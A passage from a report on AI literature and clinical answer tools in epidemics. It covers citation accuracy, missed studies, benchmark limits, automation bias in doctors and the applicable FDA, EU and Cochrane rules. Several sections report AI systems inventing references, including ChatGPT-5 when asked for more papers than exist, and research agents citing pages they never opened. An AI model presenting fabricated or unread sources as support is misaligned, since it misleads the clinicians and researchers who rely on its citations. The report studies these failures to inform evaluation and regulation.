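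Software can catch most of these mistakes because it only has to compare the reference with the record behind the number. Shin and colleagues built an AI checker that, in a test on 270 references, found 60 of the 62 faulty ones and passed 98.6% of the sound ones. An answer tool could run such a check before the doctor sees the page.

Some other AI systems still often invent references. Shi et al., in *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, tested six that write medical research papers and found that 2.9% to 36.8% of references were invented, depending on the system. Because the rates vary so much, a low rate in one tool is little evidence of a low rate in another.

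### Real papers that do not support the sentence

Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the references supported what OpenEvidence had written. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Human-AI Agreement in Citation Validation of an AI-Generated Subspecialty Anesthesiology Knowledge Base*. Ten specialists checked 570 OpenEvidence citations in a bilingual reference work for anaesthetists and failed 74 (13%).

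This is the best available figure for OpenEvidence, but it covers more than support. The specialists gave each citation one overall verdict, based on whether the article existed, whether it was relevant, whether the science was accurate and whether the translation was faithful. Some of the 74 may have failed because of the translation, which would not affect a doctor reading in English. But only one specialist judged each citation, and may have missed errors.

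An AI checker also assessed the 570 citations, and did far worse than the one that compared PubMed numbers. It marked 274 as doubtful or failed, nearly half the total, but these included only 46 of the 74 that the specialists had failed. When the researchers counted only its outright failures, it agreed with the specialists on 86% of the citations, slightly less than the 87% that a checker would have reached by passing every citation. Deciding whether a paper supports a medical claim is much harder than deciding whether a number matches a title, so nobody should assume that software that can match numbers to titles can also judge medical claims.

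According to Everything PR News, *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (*Nature Communications*, 2025) found that nearly half of one general model's full responses contained something that its sources did not fully support. This rate is for whole responses, so it can't be compared directly with the 13% for single citations. If each of ten statements in an answer independently has a 95% chance of being supported, the chance that all ten are supported is about 60%.

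Doctors can't realistically check every reference. In the Lotan study, OpenEvidence gave an average of 33 references per answer. Checking them at two minutes each would take more than an hour, and the doctor in July 2020 had only an hour for the whole question.

### Weak papers and missing papers

Researchers have least often measured the other two errors, which are the ones that produce misleading retrieval. None of the citation checks described so far graded the design of the cited studies, so they don't show how often the support is weak. Lotan and colleagues did find that most of OpenEvidence's references were recent and came from high-impact journals. This is mildly reassuring because those journals reject many poor studies, but the Surgisphere papers appeared in two of the most prestigious journals in medicine.

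The closest figure for general chatbots comes from Liu and colleagues' test, in which about a quarter of the wrongly cited studies had an ineligible design. This is a share of the chatbots' mistakes, not of all their citations.

*Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (2026) gives better figures for missing papers. It tested ChatGPT-5, Elicit, Consensus, Scite and ordinary PubMed searching on four cardiology topics. Three heart-rhythm specialists rated all the references without knowing which tool had found them, and chose the key ones. ChatGPT-5 did best, with 90% of its references rated relevant and 60% of the key ones found. Scite found 10% of the key references, and 20% of its references were relevant.

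Even the best tool missed four in ten of the papers that the specialists considered most important. The true share may be higher, because the specialists chose the key papers from those that at least one tool had retrieved. An important paper that all five tools missed was therefore not counted. The pools in TREC-COVID had the same weakness. The researchers also found a 42% overlap between the clinical studies that ChatGPT-5 retrieved and those in systematic reviews by people.

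The evidence that OpenEvidence misses papers is anecdotal. Quinnipiac University's Netter Library notes in a guide that some professors who tested the tool found that it missed newer articles, drugs and treatments. Medical librarians are well suited to investigate, but the company restricts access. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes one librarian, Michelle Kraft, who could not log in because she lacked the identification number that US health professionals have, so she could not assess the tool's sources or the precision of its searches.

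### Questions on emerging topics

In an epidemic, doctors most need recent articles. The cardiology test is one of the few to cover both mature and emerging topics, with four in total. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for a long list of references on an emerging topic, it invented some, probably because they had asked for more papers than it could find. The same could happen in the first weeks of an outbreak if a doctor asks for 20 studies of a treatment when only four exist.

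Shin and colleagues also compared topics with many and few publications. The difference in the rate of faulty references was not statistically significant, but the p-value was 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so a real difference remains quite possible. The result therefore doesn't establish Yesil Science's conclusion that popular topics are as prone to errors as obscure ones. Even an obscure heart condition has more literature than a disease in its first month, so the comparison may not apply early in an outbreak.

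The review of 11 OpenEvidence studies found that the tool did best on structured questions that guidelines already answer, and that its accuracy varied on complex cases. At the start of an epidemic, guidelines either don't exist or change every few weeks, as the advice on Ervebo did, so the tool's good results on ordinary questions may not carry over to an emergency.

### The perfect MedQA score

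In September 2026, OpenEvidence announced that its new model, Darwin, had answered every question on MedQA correctly. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that no model had done this before. Two months earlier, OpenEvidence co-founder Daniel Nadler had accused the *Nature Medicine* team of "naked intellectual dishonesty" for using MedQA and HealthBench in a comparison that OpenEvidence lost, despite the risk that models had seen the answers. His objection to MedQA would also apply to Darwin's perfect score.

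The examination score is still good evidence of broad medical knowledge, which helps a model interpret the papers it retrieves and detect claims that make no sense. But it doesn't measure how well the model retrieves papers. An examination question usually describes a patient and offers several answers, one of which experts have already agreed is correct. A model can choose that answer from memory with search switched off, and nobody checks its references.

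A simple formula shows how little a search contributes to such a score. Let k be the share of questions that a model can answer from its training, and r the share of the rest for which its search finds the right evidence and the model reads it correctly. Leaving lucky guesses aside,

score = k + (1 − k) × r

The values below are invented:

| Questions | Known from training (k) | Search succeeds (r) | Score |
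|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | 0.98 | 0.90 | 99.8% |
| Examination | 0.98 | 0.30 | 98.6% |
| New disease | 0.05 | 0.90 | 90.5% |
| New disease | 0.05 | 0.30 | 33.5% |

Scores with a good search and a poor one differ by about one point on the examination and by 57 points on a new disease. If a model already knows all the answers, k is 1 and it scores 100% whatever the value of r.

An exam in which every question has a correct option also gives a tool no credit for reporting that the answer is unknown, which was the right response to the Ebola vaccine question in June 2026.

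### EvidenceGrade

In July 2026, OpenEvidence also launched EvidenceGrade, which rates the quality of the evidence behind each answer and displays the rating beside it. The company's stated reason is that standard models tend to treat small observational studies as equal to blinded randomised trials (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). The formulas of the 2020 search engines had the same weakness.

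The feature automates GRADE, a method that Cochrane and the WHO use to rate how certain a body of evidence is. Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating and evidence from observational studies with a low one. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies are biased, disagree with each other, or are too small to give a precise result, or if unpublished results seem to be missing from the evidence. They also lower it for indirectness, when the patients, treatments or outcomes studied differ from those in the question.

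If the software assesses indirectness well, it could prevent the most likely mistake in the Ebola example. Under GRADE, the Zaire vaccine trials would count as weaker evidence about Bundibugyo virus, so the doctor would see a low rating beside a confidently worded sentence. None of the ranking methods from 2020 offered anything comparable.

However, the rating covers only the evidence behind the answer, so it can't account for a study the search missed. If the search missed the third trial in the earlier example, the other two would look more consistent and more precise. They would then get a higher GRADE rating than the full set deserves, and the doctor would be more confident in the answer even though it was worse.

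A good rating also doesn't mean the answer describes the evidence correctly. According to OpenEvidence's press release, the feature grades the evidence, not the answers. The tool could misread an excellent trial, as it misapplied the research on miscarriage, and still show a high grade.

Researchers could check the ratings by running EvidenceGrade on questions from new Cochrane reviews and comparing its grades with the reviewers'. They would have to separate disagreements about the same studies from disagreements that arise because the tool found different studies. This method cannot test the ratings on questions that no formal review has covered, because those questions have no expert grades for comparison. The company built the feature mainly for such questions, which include nearly every question in the first weeks of an epidemic.

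## Experiments with clinicians and researchers as users

An error in an AI tool's answer harms a patient only if a doctor acts on it. The doctor may first open the cited papers, notice that they are weak or concern another virus, and reject the answer. Even a doctor who believes the answer may still give the treatment they had already planned.

A simple formula shows how much each step matters:

wrong decisions = N × e × (1 − o × c) × a

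Here N is the number of answers, and e is the share of them that are misleading. The doctor opens the crucial paper for a share o of the misleading answers, and on opening it detects the error with probability c. The share of undetected errors that turn a right decision into a wrong one is a.

Suppose doctors read 10,000 answers, of which 5% are misleading. They open the crucial paper 10% of the time, catch half the errors when they do, and act on a fifth of the misleading answers they don't catch. They would then make 95 wrong decisions. Opening the paper twice as often would reduce that number to 90, while halving the tool's errors would reduce it to about 48.

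These values are invented, and *a* is especially hard to estimate. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* found that the tool often reinforced doctors' decisions instead of changing them. This limits the damage from a wrong answer, but a doctor with a wrong plan may stop looking for a better one once the tool agrees with it.

### Two user studies from the COVID-19 pandemic

In spring 2021, researchers at the University of Vermont ran a pilot trial of a database of findings that people had entered by hand after reading 1,000 COVID-19 articles. The researchers randomly assigned 17 students to use either the database or their usual search methods. Each student received eight statements about COVID-19 and had four minutes per statement to find supporting evidence in a primary study.

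Students with the database succeeded on 37 of 72 attempts (51%), and the others on 12 of 64 (19%). The database group also found correct evidence at about four times the rate of the other group (hazard ratio 4.01, 95% confidence interval 2.43 to 6.58). Many students in the other group said that four minutes was not enough.

The trial, published in 2022, is one of the few that measured both accuracy and time. But the researchers had made sure that the database could answer every question, whereas a doctor's question might fall outside any set of 1,000 papers. One of the researchers also had a financial interest in the company that developed the database. The students were timed as they looked for papers to support statements presented as facts, so the trial gives little indication of whether they could recognise a false claim.

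The other study asked doctors which search engine they preferred. Lahav, Saad Falcon and colleagues (2021), in *A Search Engine for Discovery of Scientific Challenges and Directions*, describe an engine that finds sentences about unsolved problems and possible research directions in CORD-19. Nine doctors who were active in COVID-19 research used it and PubMed for tasks such as finding problems with vaccines for children. They then rated both on a seven-point scale, which the researchers converted to percentages:

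| | New engine | PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| Search quality | 90% | 48% |
| Usefulness | 94% | 57% |
| Interface | 91% | 68% |
| Overall | 92% | 59% |

In a separate test, ten people with scientific training had three minutes per query. With the new engine, they found an average of 6.4 research directions and 4.5 problems, compared with 2.0 and 2.2 with PubMed.

These results show that the engine did the job its developers built it for, which PubMed was not built to do, but they don't show that its users reached sounder conclusions, because the tasks had no correct answers to compare them with. The developers' definition of a research direction also included hypotheses and speculation, so finding three times as many directions did not mean finding three times as much evidence. Users also can't give an engine a lower rating for leaving out an important trial unless they know the trial exists.

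### How often readers open the cited papers

Members of the public rarely open the sources behind an AI answer. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed browsing by 900 US adults throughout March 2025. Participants clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. The researchers counted only the first three cited sources, so the true figure for citations may be a little higher.

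In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates opened few sources even though their task was to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students clicked on only about 12% of them and hovered over about 22%. Average satisfaction was still above 4 out of 5 for most systems, including some with less accurate references.

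Researchers seem to check more often. *Introducing ORKG ASK* (2025) reports that ORKG ASK, an AI search tool for scholarly papers, recorded 67,949 questions and 19,723 clicks on outgoing links between May 2024 and February 2025. So at most 29% of questions led to a click, and fewer if some users opened several links for one question.

Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, studied 258,935 queries to the Allen Institute for AI's Asta tools. Users engaged more with the supporting citations as they gained experience, but fewer than 10% made ten or more queries. The median session with the question-answering tool lasted eight minutes, and the tool typically took two minutes to write an answer.

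The only available evidence on doctors is self-reported. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* describes interviews by NBC in which most doctors said they opened OpenEvidence's sources only after an unexpected result. This habit is efficient because surprising answers are more likely to be wrong, but it misses errors that match what the doctor already believes. A doctor who expects the Ebola vaccine to work against Bundibugyo virus would see no reason to check an answer that said so.

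An AI system may cite a paper without opening it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) measured, on several sets of questions, how often research agents opened the pages they cited. Claude Opus 5.5 opened between 0.2% and 2.3% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 between 1.1% and 3.5%, Luna between 9% and 19%, and Sol between 16% and 30%. The agents may have relied on extracts in the search results, which can omit a study's design and limitations. These were general research tasks, so the rates may not apply to medical answer tools.

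### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output when checking it oneself would have revealed the error. Researchers measure it by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

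| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases with wrong advice, the reasoning score on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the wrong advice was probably even larger.

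The course did not fully protect the doctors, though it may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. But *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier research, found one study in which knowledge of AI had no effect on clinicians' decisions and another in which it made their decisions worse.

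Experience gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
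|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found a similar pattern for ear infections. On its index of automation bias, a value above 1 means the AI advice misled people towards the wrong diagnosis. Medical students scored 1.4 and doctors with at least 11 years of experience scored 0.9, but early in an epidemic no doctor has years of experience with the disease.

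People also follow wrong advice less often in some settings. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 assessments with help from a highly accurate model. The model was wrong in 120 of them, and the pathologists switched from a correct diagnosis to the model's wrong one in only 12. They could check its prediction against the tissue image, whereas a doctor has to find and read a paper to check a claim about a treatment. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

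### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant experiment for answer tools, reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They gave 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a tool that searches guidelines and a textbook, along with the passages it cited. After judging whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they could change their own.

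Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and changed 23 of their 521 right answers to wrong ones. Their judgement of the citations was closely related to whether they followed the advice:

| | Doctor saw a supporting citation | Doctor saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

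When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, about two-thirds of the doctors gave up a correct answer. They had all just rated the cited text, with the relevant sentences highlighted, so getting doctors to open citations more often would not be enough to prevent such errors.

The experiment does not prove that the citations caused the doctors to change their minds. The doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have accepted the answer first and then read the passage generously. The second row of the table also covers only 48 decisions. To separate cause from effect, researchers would have to use the design Chanda and colleagues propose, which pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, contradict it or are merely related to it, or with no citations.

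The problem could be worse in an epidemic. CORA drew on established guidelines and a textbook, and Chanda and colleagues reason that none of these could truly have supported a wrong answer, so a more careful reader could in principle have noticed the mismatch. But in May 2020, an answer tool could have accurately cited the Lancet paper on hydroxychloroquine for a false claim, and a doctor who checked the citation perfectly would have become more convinced of that claim.

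*AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when the advice came with visual explanations.

### Time pressure

An emergency leaves doctors less time to check what they read. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts did this alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. Each time, they had a time limit for half the images.

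With AI, the experts were more accurate on average, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. This happened no more often under the time limit, but the resulting errors were larger. The experts also relied on the advice more when time was short. A standard measure of such reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

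If an expert first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. Moving halfway is often sensible, so a high weight isn't necessarily an error, but it becomes dangerous when the advice is wrong and the expert has no time to find out. In Rosbach and colleagues' analysis, the AI estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own, and its influence grew under the time limit.

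Earlier experiments outside medicine gave conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the effect may depend on the task. Literature search is probably one of the more vulnerable tasks, because a doctor in a hurry is likely to skip the cited papers altogether, whereas a hurried pathologist still sees the image. None of these experiments varied the time available for a literature search, so this is a prediction, although CO-Search's developers had the same worry in 2020.

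Time pressure also strengthens the case for using AI. In *The PERFORM Study*, trainee doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology answered 73.2% of questions correctly without a time limit and 49.6% with one. Language models' scores fell less, from 76.9% to 67.5%. Hurried doctors therefore have more to gain from good AI advice, but they are also less able to recognise when it is wrong.

### Trials in which assistance helped

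Early trials found little benefit from giving doctors a chatbot. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared doctors with access to GPT-4 to doctors with only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 participants had median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it failed to use much of what it could offer.

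Later results are better. *AI Consilium* describes a second trial by Goh and colleagues in which GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions about patient care, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Inexperienced doctors may benefit most. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

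The CORA experiment gives a rough idea of when assistance stops being worthwhile. Doctors adopted its answer in 64.3% of cases in which only CORA was right, and gave up their own in 35.4% of cases in which only they were right. If these rates stayed the same,

change in accuracy = 0.643 × (share where only the tool is right) − 0.354 × (share where only the doctor is right)

In the experiment, only the tool was right in 23.2% of cases and only the doctor in 6.5%, which gives a calculated gain in accuracy of 12.6 points, close to the 11.8 observed. If those shares were reversed, accuracy would fall by 4 points. Assistance would lower accuracy if cases in which only the doctor was right were more than about 1.8 times as common as cases in which only the tool was right. That is unlikely for ordinary medical questions, but could happen if the tool's index were months out of date and doctors had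 heard the latest advice from colleagues.

Doctors also leave many questions unanswered when they search without AI. In *To Compare PubMed Clinical Queries and UpToDate in Teaching Information Mastery*, trainee doctors found answers to 41% of their questions with a PubMed search designed for clinicians, and to 74% with the reference work UpToDate. The median time to an answer was 30 minutes with PubMed and 15 with UpToDate. *Answers to Questions Posed During Daily Patient Care* analysed searches by hospital doctors from 2005 to 2007. They found at least a partial answer in 63% of PubMed searches and 83% of UpToDate searches, after four or five minutes on average.

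In *Development of a Search Strategy for an Evidence Based Retrieval Service*, answering a clinical question with a thorough search took an average of 147 minutes. Searching took less than 50 of those minutes, and checking the relevance and quality of the articles took most of the rest. A tool that only speeds up the search would therefore save at most about a third of the time.

Clinicians can also miss important evidence without AI. Lahav and colleagues point to cases in which researchers had reported problems with a treatment but parts of the medical profession did not notice, leading to more illness and death. A fair trial of an answer tool has to compare its failures with those that occur without it.

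### How errors spread through research

Researchers usually have more time than doctors to check papers, but their mistakes can reach more people because an error in a review can influence other reviews, new trials and treatment guidelines.

Shared collections make it more likely that several reviews will miss the same study. Butcher, Sampson and colleagues (2022), in *The currency and completeness of specialized databases of COVID-19 publications*, found that such collections held 83% to 93% of primary studies, but that only 60% to 78% of new articles had appeared in them within two weeks. They considered the best collections good enough to replace subscription databases in systematic reviews.

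This is a reasonable conclusion for a single review. But if ten teams rely on one collection that holds 93% of the studies, all ten will miss the same 7%. If two teams used separate collections that each missed a random 7%, only about 0.5% of studies would be missing from both. Ten reviews that agree may therefore provide little more assurance than one. England's guideline body, NICE, found shared registers useful for its rapid COVID-19 guidelines but still needed its own searches, according to *The NICE search filters for treating and managing COVID-19*.

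A skewed set of papers can also lead researchers to design the wrong trial. In the earlier example of a missing study, the combined risk ratio was 0.82 with all three trials and 0.70 without the unfavourable one. Suppose a team uses the second figure to plan a new trial, and 20% of patients die without the drug. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

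patients, where p₁ and p₂ are the death rates without and with the drug. A risk ratio of 0.70 implies a death rate of 14% with the drug and requires about 610 patients per group. If the true ratio is 0.82, the rate is 16.4% and the trial needs about 1,800. With only 610, it would have a 37% chance of detecting the benefit. The team would probably report that the drug had no significant effect, and doctors might abandon a treatment that works.

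Answer tools can mislead researchers about what to study. Haddad and colleagues found that Asta's users often asked it to identify gaps in the research. If the tool fails to retrieve a study, it may report a gap that doesn't exist, and a team could spend months repeating published work. In an epidemic, a repeated trial would also compete for patients with trials of untested treatments.

Guidelines can then bring an error back to clinicians. If a committee relies on a skewed review, its recommendation enters the collections that answer tools search, such as CORA's, which included 72 guidelines. A doctor who opened the citation would find an official document that fully supported the answer, and would have to trace the recommendation back through the review to discover that a trial was missing.

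## What current rules and professional guidance require

Medical device laws in the United States and the European Union cover some of the software that helps doctors make decisions. These laws bind the company that sells a tool, not the doctor who reads its answers, and they affect literature triage only if the tool counts as a device. Professional guidance for teams that write systematic reviews covers how they may use AI and what they must report.

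### The FDA's four conditions

US law defines a device by its intended use, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* notes that manufacturers are responsible for complying with the law. In December 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it interprets that exclusion in the current version of *Clinical Decision Support Software*, dated 29 January 2026. The guidance is not binding, though the law it interprets is.

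Software has to meet four conditions to qualify for the exclusion:

| Condition | What it means for a literature tool |
|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images or signals | A tool that also interprets scans or heart traces fails |
| It displays or analyses medical information | Peer-reviewed studies and guidelines qualify |
| It supports a health professional's decision without directing it | A ranked list of treatment options qualifies, but advice to patients does not |
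| The professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation | The doctor must be able to see and judge the studies |

A search engine that only lists papers is unlikely to count as a device because it makes no recommendations. Under the guidance, software that matches a patient's details to peer-reviewed papers on related topics is also not treated as a device if it meets the fourth condition. An answer tool can qualify for the same treatment on the same terms, but it requires more explanation because it interprets the papers for the doctor.

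Two of the conditions are harder to apply in an epidemic. The guidance counts peer-reviewed studies as medical information, along with other material independently verified to a similar standard, but it does not mention preprints. A cautious company might therefore have left out the dexamethasone preprint of June 2020.

The third condition normally requires the tool to offer more than one option. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a tool that recommends it, as long as the tool meets the other conditions. Answer tools benefit from this policy because they often recommend one treatment. But early in an epidemic, doctors may not know whether only one option is appropriate.

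### What a doctor must be able to review

The guidance explains the fourth condition with two similar programs that rank drugs using a database of clinical studies. The program for cancer drugs is not a device. It tells the doctor how it selected the studies, identifies the full reports, and summarises the strength of each study, including the number of patients and whether it was randomised. It also shows which studies best match the patient. The program for depression drugs is a device because it does not provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies.

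These examples come close to requiring a tool to show how much weight each source deserves as evidence. An answer tool would fall short of the cancer example if it cited a case series of 30 patients and a trial of 3,000 in the same way, or if it answered a question about Bundibugyo virus by citing a trial of a Zaire ebolavirus vaccine without noting that the vaccine targets a different virus. The examples could also be a problem for tools that rely on abstracts, since doctors often cannot open the full paper without a subscription.

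However, the condition covers only what the tool shows, so a doctor can review every cited paper without learning that the tool missed the most important trial. The FDA recommends that companies describe how they validated their software, but a tool that meets all four conditions does not need the agency's clearance, so the company can put it on the market without first proving to the FDA that it finds the right studies.

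### Urgent decisions

Software intended for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth condition, because the FDA considers a doctor unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. The agency also says that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. Its examples of devices include alarms for stroke and sepsis. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA moved this limit from the third condition to the fourth in January 2026 without changing its overall approach. The agency still has not said which decisions count as time-critical.

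The guidance makes no exception for public health emergencies, and not every decision in an epidemic is urgent. A hospital committee choosing a treatment protocol for next month has time to read the trials, but a doctor whose patient is struggling to breathe does not, and both might type the same question into the same tool. Because the rule depends on intended use, a company could argue that it sells the tool only for non-urgent questions, even if some doctors use it for urgent ones.

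The FDA can also authorise unapproved devices during a declared emergency, as it did for COVID-19 tests and ventilators. This power could bring an answer tool to doctors sooner if the tool counts as a device, but it would make no difference to a tool that falls outside the device rules.

### The EU's device rules and the AI Act

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions belongs at least in class IIa, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent body has to assess products in class IIa or above before the company can sell them. The regulation has no equivalent of the US exclusion for software whose basis a doctor can review. *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies* (2024) draws the same contrast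 between the EU, which treats decision support as at least a moderate-risk device, and the US, which exempts non-urgent advice that comes with its evidence.

EU guidance on the regulation excludes software that only performs a simple search, or that provides scientific literature without directing it at individual patients, so the CORD-19 search engines would probably fall outside the rules. The rules would probably cover a question-answering tool that recommends a treatment for a particular patient.

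At least one answer tool, Prof. Valmed, has been approved as a class IIb device, in 2025, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026). It uses a ChatGPT model to answer questions from a curated database of guidelines and published papers. Approval does not guarantee strong clinical evidence. The same paper cites a review of 903 AI devices that the FDA had approved by August 2024, in which 24% had no clinical performance study and only 2% of the studies were randomised trials. Those figures cover many kinds of US devices, so they are weak evidence about Prof. Valmed itself.

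The AI Act adds further duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. A medical device that needs independent assessment and relies on AI generally counts as high-risk. The EU has now postponed these duties. HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* reports that Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and the amendments were in force by the end of July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). There are two new dates:

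| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The stand-alone group includes software that triages emergency patients but not software that triages papers. The later date would apply to an answer tool that is a medical device, but the tool must already comply with the device regulation. In an emergency, a national authority can allow a device onto its market before the assessment is complete if this is in the interest of public health.

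OpenEvidence stopped serving the EU and the UK in April 2026. WWWhatsnew's *OpenEvidence* (2026) reproduces the notice, in which the company blames "mounting regulatory uncertainty" and names the AI Act among other rules. The withdrawal does not show that EU law forbids such tools, since Prof. Valmed had already received approval. Nor did the AI Act require the company to leave the UK, since the Act does not apply there, as Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* points out.

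### What review teams must justify and report

The most detailed requirements for literature tools come from organisations that publish systematic reviews. Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE) is a set of recommendations for everyone involved, including reviewers, software developers and publishers. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025) explains how Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence apply RAISE. The statement covers teams that publish with any of these four organisations, but not a doctor who consults an answer tool or a health ministry that writes its own review.

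A team may use AI if it can demonstrate that this will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. It should plan the use in its protocol and then report:

- the name and version of each tool, and the date of use
- what the tool did, and at which stages of the review
- the evidence that the tool is sound and suits this particular review
- the tool's limitations and how they might affect the result
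- who funded the tool, and any interest the reviewers have in it

Where practical, the team should also publish its prompts, the tool's outputs and its code, and describe how it checked the outputs. It must declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible or how certain the evidence is, but it generally does not have to declare AI help with spelling or grammar.

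The position sets no minimum recall, but it requires the team to consider who will use the review, how much error those users can tolerate, and whether earlier evaluations covered similar topics. A team that is still unsure may need to pilot the tool on its own records. This flexibility is reasonable, but two teams could reach opposite decisions about the same tool, whereas Cochrane's 99% rule for its classifiers is clear-cut.

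The examples of judgements that a team must declare do not include searching, the stage where AI tools have performed worst. A team that used a chatbot to find studies would still have to report this under the general requirement to name the affected stages. But a reader who checks only the examples could overlook searching, the stage where a trial is most likely to be missed.

Developers have no comparable obligation. Flemyng and colleagues call on them to publish how their tools work, how they tested them, and what limitations and biases the tools have. A review team can refuse to use a tool if its developer hasn't published this information, which gives developers some reason to provide it.

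AI still needs oversight when urgency is a reason for using it. *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of Cochrane's group for rapid reviews, which take shortcuts to finish sooner and are common in outbreaks. Under this position, review authors should not fully automate any step, and a person must verify all AI outputs and make the final decisions.

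The group encourages teams to use AI as a second check. In many rapid reviews, only one person screens each abstract, and Gartlehner and colleagues estimated in earlier work that a single screener misses 13% of the relevant studies. If 100 studies were eligible, a program that rechecked the rejected records and caught 90% of the mistakes would recover about 12 of the 13 missed. The gain would be smaller if the person and the program tended to miss the same records, such as those without abstracts.

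The ban on full automation is harder to defend now than when the group issued it in November 2025. The group cited a review in which AI tools made the wrong inclusion decision in 0% to 29% of cases, with a median of 10%. In results Cao presented in May 2026, otto-SR found more of the eligible studies than the human screeners did. A person who overruled such a program could make the review worse. But otto-SR's results come from reviews of established topics, and nobody has shown that it would do as well on a new disease. The group plans to revisit its statement at least biannually.

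### The WHO's guidance

The World Health Organization published guidance in January 2024 on large multi-modal models, which can take in more than one kind of data, such as text and images. It makes more than 40 non-binding recommendations to governments, developers and health services. The guidance covers both clinical care and scientific research, so it applies to tools that answer questions and to models that help with literature reviews.

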